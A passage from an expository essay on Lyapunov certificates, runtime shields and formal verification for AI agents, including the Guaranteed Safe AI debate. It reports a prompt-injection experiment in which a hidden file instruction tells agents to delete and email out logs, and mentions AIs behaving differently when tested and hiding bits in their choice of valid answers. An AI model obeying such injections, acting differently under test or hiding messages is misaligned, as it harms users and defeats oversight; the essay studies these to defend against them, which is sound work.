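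Every term on the right counts against stability, so the result depends entirely on the assumed rate $\gamma$. The theorem requires, for every fixed setting of the agent, a known function $V$ that shrinks at this rate as the physical system and the agent's memory evolve. Finding such a function is the unsolved problem for a language-model agent, whose memory includes the transcript. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that checking their bounds "may be nontrivial" for language models. Their simulations use small linear systems and simple switching rules, with no language model.

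The assumption about $\gamma$ also conflicts with the assumption that $V$ is at least some positive multiple of the squared size of the full state, which includes the goal settings. If the goal setting stays fixed at 1, $V$ can never fall below a positive number, yet the assumption about $\gamma$ requires it to keep shrinking towards zero. Both assumptions can hold at every state only if the parameters and goal settings are already zero.

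A simpler theorem in the same paper, which covers adaptation and switching but not goals, avoids the conflict because its $V$ measures only the physical state. Extending this solution to goals would require every goal to have the same resting state, so it would not cover an agent whose new goal sends it to a different place.

Wang gives a candidate Lyapunov function, $V = \|x - x^*\|^2$, where $x$ is the agent's state and $x^*$ is a hypothetical state in which unwanted content has taken hold. If $V$ changed on average by at most $-\alpha V + \beta$ per step, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, its average would settle at or below $\beta/\alpha$, as for the cart under bounded pushes. But nobody can check this condition without knowing the true state space and transition probabilities of a deployed model, so Wang calls the argument "not a theorem".

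Engineers can avoid the problem by keeping the language model out of the part that needs a proof. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which the model only adjusts targets or limits every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller keeps the machine stable. Du and Chan treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance and assume it is bounded with high probability. If the controller tolerates such disturbances, the machine should stay near its proper course. They offer this as "a design template, not a theorem", and identify the lack of Lyapunov proofs for such systems as the main theoretical gap. Even a complete proof of the machine's stability would not cover the language model's choice of target.

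### A certificate attached to the tools

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, apply a similar separation to software agents. They place a filter, called a shield, between the model and its tools. An engineer describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files, and each combination of answers is one state. The method uses logs of earlier runs to estimate how often each tool call leads from one state to another, and adds a margin for sampling error. It then forbids enough calls to bring the worst-case probability of irreversible harm within a set number of steps below a chosen limit.

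The calculation assumes that the model makes the most harmful permitted call at every step, so the bound holds for any model behind the shield. An operator can therefore replace the model without a new proof.

Baheri and Wei tested seven agents in a simulated file system, running each for 150 episodes. One agent was scripted, and the other six were three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, each at two randomness settings. In 39 of the 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the firm's logs and email them out. The worst agent caused harm in 84.7 per cent of episodes without the shield, while none of the 1,050 episodes with the shield ended in harm.

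The bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects what a tool call does next. If an omitted detail can shift the outcome probabilities of a call by half a percentage point, the bound rises by up to 5 points over ten calls, which is the entire risk limit in this experiment. The researchers' test for omitted details cannot detect such a small shift, because chance alone produced apparent shifts of up to about 10 points. The test did detect a larger omission when they deliberately left out whether the agent had received confirmation, but they note that passing it never proves the chosen facts are sufficient.

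The shield's certificate also does not cover whether the agent completes its task. At one setting, the smallest Qwen model satisfied the certificate by always halting safely, but it never completed its task. Of these proposals, the shield comes closest to providing a certificate for a language-model agent. It bounds the probability of specified harms through specified tools, but the bound depends on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the logs, and the shield was tested in simulated environments. No deployed language-model agent yet has a certificate in the strict sense of a checked proof that its behaviour stays within an intended region.

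## Arguments over whether a certificate can state the intended goal

The certificates in the earlier sections prove convergence to a target that someone specified. Researchers have proposed two approaches for agents whose goal nobody specified. The first is to infer the goal from behaviour. If an agent keeps returning to the same outcome whatever disturbs it, perhaps that outcome is its goal, and a proof that the agent converges to it also specifies the goal. The second is to prove that the agent's effects on the world stay within limits people have set, without specifying its goal.

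### Reading a goal from a basin

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint made the first idea precise by defining an optimizing system as one that tends towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, even if something perturbs it on the way. A configuration here is the physical state of everything involved, including the agent.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly stepping downhill on $(x^2-2)^2$. If somebody overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still arrives at the right answer, within limits. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

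$$x' = x\,(1.8 - 0.4x^2),$$

which leads to $\sqrt2$ from any estimate between 0 and 2.12. From 2.2 it leads to $-\sqrt2$ instead, and from 3 it diverges. Other examples are a building crew that replaces a wall someone knocked down overnight, and a tree that grows a new trunk after being cut at the base. Billiard balls bouncing around a table do not qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

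The main attraction of this definition is that an observer can apply it without knowing what the agent is thinking, or even which part of the system is the agent. We can learn what the tree tends towards by interfering with it and watching what grows back, even though no part of the tree does the optimizing. The definition also covers changes of goal. Altering a few bits of a robot's memory could make it carry a vase to a different place. The configuration includes that memory, so the alteration moves the system into another basin, much as in the goal-as-state reading.

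A Lyapunov certificate proves that a system converges in the way Flint's definition describes. If having a goal means meeting that definition, the certificate also states the goal.

### How large is a basin?

Flint requires the target set to be smaller than the basin, because otherwise a capped bottle would count as optimizing to keep its water in. But any comparison of their sizes depends on how the observer describes the system.

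Suppose the target makes up one in 100 of the basin's configurations. Suppose we then add three decimal digits to the description of the state, and the system resets them to zero at every step. The basin now has 1,000 times as many configurations and the target has no more, so the target makes up one in 100,000. By this measure the system has become a far more powerful optimizer, although it has only gained the ability to clear three digits. The critic who raised this problem suggested always using the simplest adequate description, but conceded that observers with different ideas of simplicity could still disagree.

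Counting fails for infinite sets. The positive numbers and the numbers between 1.41 and 1.42 pair off exactly, so neither set has more members. Measuring length instead makes the answer depend on the coordinates. For the plant $\dot x = x^3 - x$, the target $|x| \le 0.1$ is a tenth as long as the basin $|x| < 1$. If we describe the same plant by $y = x/\sqrt{1-x^2}$, the basin becomes the whole number line and the target's share of its length is zero.

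*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* proposes measuring the basin and the target by probability. If the plant's starting states are spread evenly over the basin, only 10 per cent of them lie in the target, so it is notable that they all end up there. Convergence is much less notable if 95 per cent already start in the target. These probabilities do not depend on the choice of coordinates, but someone has to specify which starting states are likely.

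These objections don't affect the certificates. Lyapunov's theorem doesn't depend on comparing the sizes of two sets, and a function $V$ that decreases along every trajectory still decreases when we write it in terms of $y$. The objections apply to the further step of treating convergence as a sign that the system has a goal.

The observer's choices can change the target as well as its size, which is a more awkward problem. For example, a satellite with thrusters stays in its orbit if we count the thrusters as part of the system and air drag as a disturbance. If we instead count drag as part of the system and the thrusters as a disturbance, it tends towards crashing to the ground.

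*Defining optimization* accepts that any system with an attractor, however simple, is an optimizer, and treats agents as the more interesting special case. Another critic of Flint's definition argues that learning distinguishes agents, because an agent can reach its goal in many different worlds without being told in advance which one it is in. Flint's example of a ball in a valley illustrates the difference if we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. While the ball rolls freely, the robot has nothing to do, and an observer sees the same basin with or without it. The robot's goal becomes visible only when something blocks the ball.

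### Many rewards for one behaviour

An observer who knows that a system is an agent still cannot determine its goal from its behaviour alone. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, and a basic result in the field is that many different reward functions explain the same behaviour.

A hypothetical robot starts in a corridor, two steps from a charging station that stands against a wall at the right-hand end. At every step the robot tries to move right, and once it reaches the station the wall keeps it there. With a discount factor of 0.9, this behaviour is optimal for all four rewards in the table. The last two columns show what an optimal robot would do under each reward if somebody removed the wall or put an off switch at its starting point.

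| Reward at each step | Wall removed | Off switch added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the station, 0 elsewhere | Stops at the station | Ignores the switch |
| 0 at the station, −1 elsewhere | Stops at the station | Switches itself off |
| 1 for every attempt to move right | Runs past the station | Ignores the switch |
| 0 always | Could do anything | Could do anything |

The switch ends the run immediately, with no further reward or penalty. Under the first reward, walking to the station and staying there gives a return of $0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots = 8.1$, so the robot has no reason to press the switch. Under the second, walking there gives a return of $-(1 + 0.9) = -1.9$, while pressing the switch gives 0.

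The first two rewards are an instance of a general rule. Take any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, and add $\gamma\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)$ to the reward at each step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an endless run, nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\bigr] = -\Phi(x_0).$$

The addition's total depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't influence, so it never changes which policy is best. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Phi = 10$ everywhere, the addition is −1 per step, which turns the first reward into the second. No experiment with endless runs could distinguish the two rewards, but the off switch does because it cuts the sum short.

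These examples also assume the robot is good at achieving its goal. A robot whose goal was to reach the left-hand end, but whose motor was wired backwards, would behave the same way.

Convergence is still evidence about goals because it rules some of them out. If the robot is competent, it is not being rewarded for reaching the left-hand end. Certifying the robot's behaviour in more situations rules out more goals. A proof that the robot stops at the station with or without the wall would eliminate the third reward, just as moving the coin showed that the CoinRun agent was not pursuing it. The remaining rewards favour the same behaviour throughout the certified domain but may differ outside it.

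If the domain covers every situation the agent will ever meet, the disagreement has no consequences, and nobody needs to know the true reward. Coverage may be nearly complete for a spacecraft that only docks, but not for an agent that takes on any task its users give it. For such an agent, a basin measured in some situations is weak evidence about what it will pursue in others.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

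The second approach sets limits on the agent's effects instead of trying to find out what the agent wants. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of proposals with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

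The stability proofs in the earlier sections are small examples of this scheme. The plant's equations are the world model, the safe set or the target is the specification, and a program such as alpha-beta-CROWN is the verifier.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that covers all inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation or, failing that, an estimate that approaches such a bound as computing time increases. In each case, the world model has to include all future effects that matter to the specification, and where it is uncertain, it should allow for more outcomes than can actually occur.

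They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A system could also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. They take civil engineering as their model for progress, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

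Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, as an example specification, that a system should never take an action that could plausibly cause harm to a human. Writing this as a formula requires formal definitions of harm and causation. They point to theoretical proposals for both but acknowledge that neither is easy to formalize in general. Where no single specification is adequate, they suggest using several, or a probability distribution over many.

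### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that with this scheme "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because people now have to be convinced that the world model matches the world instead of that the AI is safe. Hatfield-Dodds would rather examine the threats directly. The talk also argues that networks with billions of weights are far too large for verification tools.

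Andrew Dickson, another critic, illustrates the point about world models with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to check the onboard software for internal faults, but the proof did not cover the landing, or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, about 40 per cent of missions would still fail even with perfect software.

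Dickson also doubts that anyone can write the specification for some of the most important threats. One example is a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. Whether its output does harm depends on what other people later do with it, since even a genuine photograph can mislead when posted with the wrong caption.

The sharpest disagreement is about machines that make DNA to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should come with a proof that they cannot produce anything dangerous. Dickson replied that predicting what a new virus does to a person would take a simulation of the whole body over years. In 2022, a leading research group simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

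In a published reply to both critics, one of the framework's co-authors argues that a world model need not be exact, as long as the range of outcomes it allows always includes the true one. The earlier model of a plant whose cubic coefficient lies between 1 and 2 was of this kind. For DNA, the co-author argues, it would be enough to compare each protein that a sequence encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, to check whether it can help a virus enter a cell. A machine could then reject every sequence that might, though this caution would also exclude some useful gene therapies.

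This is a good answer to the demand for a simulated body, but it replaces the specification "cannot harm a human" with the narrower "cannot get a virus into a human cell". Dickson had already mentioned one harm that the narrower version leaves out, a sequence that somebody inserts into a person's DNA with gene-editing tools. Omohundro suggests avoiding the biology entirely by having the machine make only sequences on an approved list. A proof that it keeps to the list looks feasible, but a safety board must decide what goes on the list, and the proof does not cover the board's judgement.

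For systems too unpredictable to model far ahead, the co-author suggests that a verifier prove only that the next two steps leave the system in a state from which a simple backup controller can rescue it. If the next check fails, the backup takes over. This shortens the period that the world model has to predict, but the backup controller still needs its own proof.

The co-author also proposes limiting how much an untrustworthy AI can achieve through its choice of answer. If a task has exactly one correct answer, such as sorting a list of numbers, and a verifier checks that the AI's answer is correct, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, so its goals hardly matter. But if 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the AI can choose among them for reasons of its own, and its choice can carry ten bits of hidden information.

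The two sides disagree less about goals than the titles suggest. The co-author says the approach is meant to contain an advanced AI while still getting useful work out of it, not to shape the AI's goals. It suits electrical grids and supply chains better than chatbots or anything that depends on what particular people do. The guarantee concerns the world model and the AI's proposed outputs, so nobody has to verify the large network's billions of weights.

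Hatfield-Dodds answered that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible and the dangers of general AI to show that it is important, but added that these are often different advocates. The criticism is fair where people present the framework as a general solution. It has less force against the narrower proposal to put a verified filter between an AI and a power grid.

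### What cheaper proofs change

Recent progress in AI provides evidence on part of this dispute. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would make formal verification far cheaper, because a proof checker catches any invalid proof, as in LLM2Cert. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025) reported late that year that off-the-shelf models could turn 27 per cent of a large set of formal specifications into verified programs in Lean, and 82 per cent in Dafny, a language designed for verification. By September 2026, Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026).

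A month later, Anthropic also published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which is about ordinary software. Researchers from the company and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call these libraries. For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could never establish this, because there are 18 billion billion possible inputs of eight bytes alone. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to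 *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) on the Russian technology site OpenNET. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

This answers the objection that proofs require too much labour, at least for software of this kind. It also partly answers another worry of Dickson's, that nobody can tell whether the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. These proofs are about compiled code, so a user can compare the program on a computer with the verified one, byte by byte. This comparison does not help with faulty hardware or with an AI service that runs on somebody else's servers.

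But Dickson had expected AI to help with proofs, and thought the main difficulty would be the world model and the specification. Both were unusually easy here. The proofs rely on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The designers of RISC-V publish a definition of what each instruction does, and manufacturers build chips to match it, whereas nobody can make the wind or a crowd of people match a definition.

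According to OpenNET, the specifications were converted automatically from existing tests. "Does not crash" means much the same for every program, so nobody had to work out what each library is for. A library that returned immediately without doing anything would pass. Claude went further with zlib, a compression library, and proved that the Linux kernel's version conforms to the published standard for its data format. This was possible because engineers had written that standard in 1996.

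Where no specification exists, AI can write one, but these specifications are less reliable than the proofs. *The proof is in the spec* (2026), by Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, collects several measurements of this. When frontier models wrote formal descriptions of real systems, nearly all were well formed, but they scored only about 46 per cent for agreement with the code. In another study, an agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, of which 89.5 per cent compiled but only 60.5 per cent kept the original meaning.

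One example starts with a deliberately false claim, "if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$" (the correct value is 45). A model that translates mathematics into Lean added the condition that $x$ is a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the translated statement applies to nothing, and Lean can prove it even though the original claim is false. Similarly, a stability certificate for an empty set of starting states would be sound but useless.

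Quick proofs can catch some of these errors. A prover can check whether the assumptions contradict each other, which would have exposed this example immediately. It can also derive surprising consequences of a specification for its writers to review, as the framework's co-author suggests. Neither check helps if the specification is consistent and its writers do not notice that it omits something they care about.

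Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has brought verification into the mainstream, but has little confidence in a system just because someone calls it verified. The newsletter gives two reasons for such doubt. A proof may ignore a physical route of attack, such as a secret leaking through the time a computation takes. Or people may have failed to say what they want, which the newsletter calls the elicitation problem. Its author asks whether anyone is working on that problem. The author has also dropped "guaranteed safe" from the newsletter's name, partly because the word "guarantee" does not suggest one imperfect layer of protection among several.
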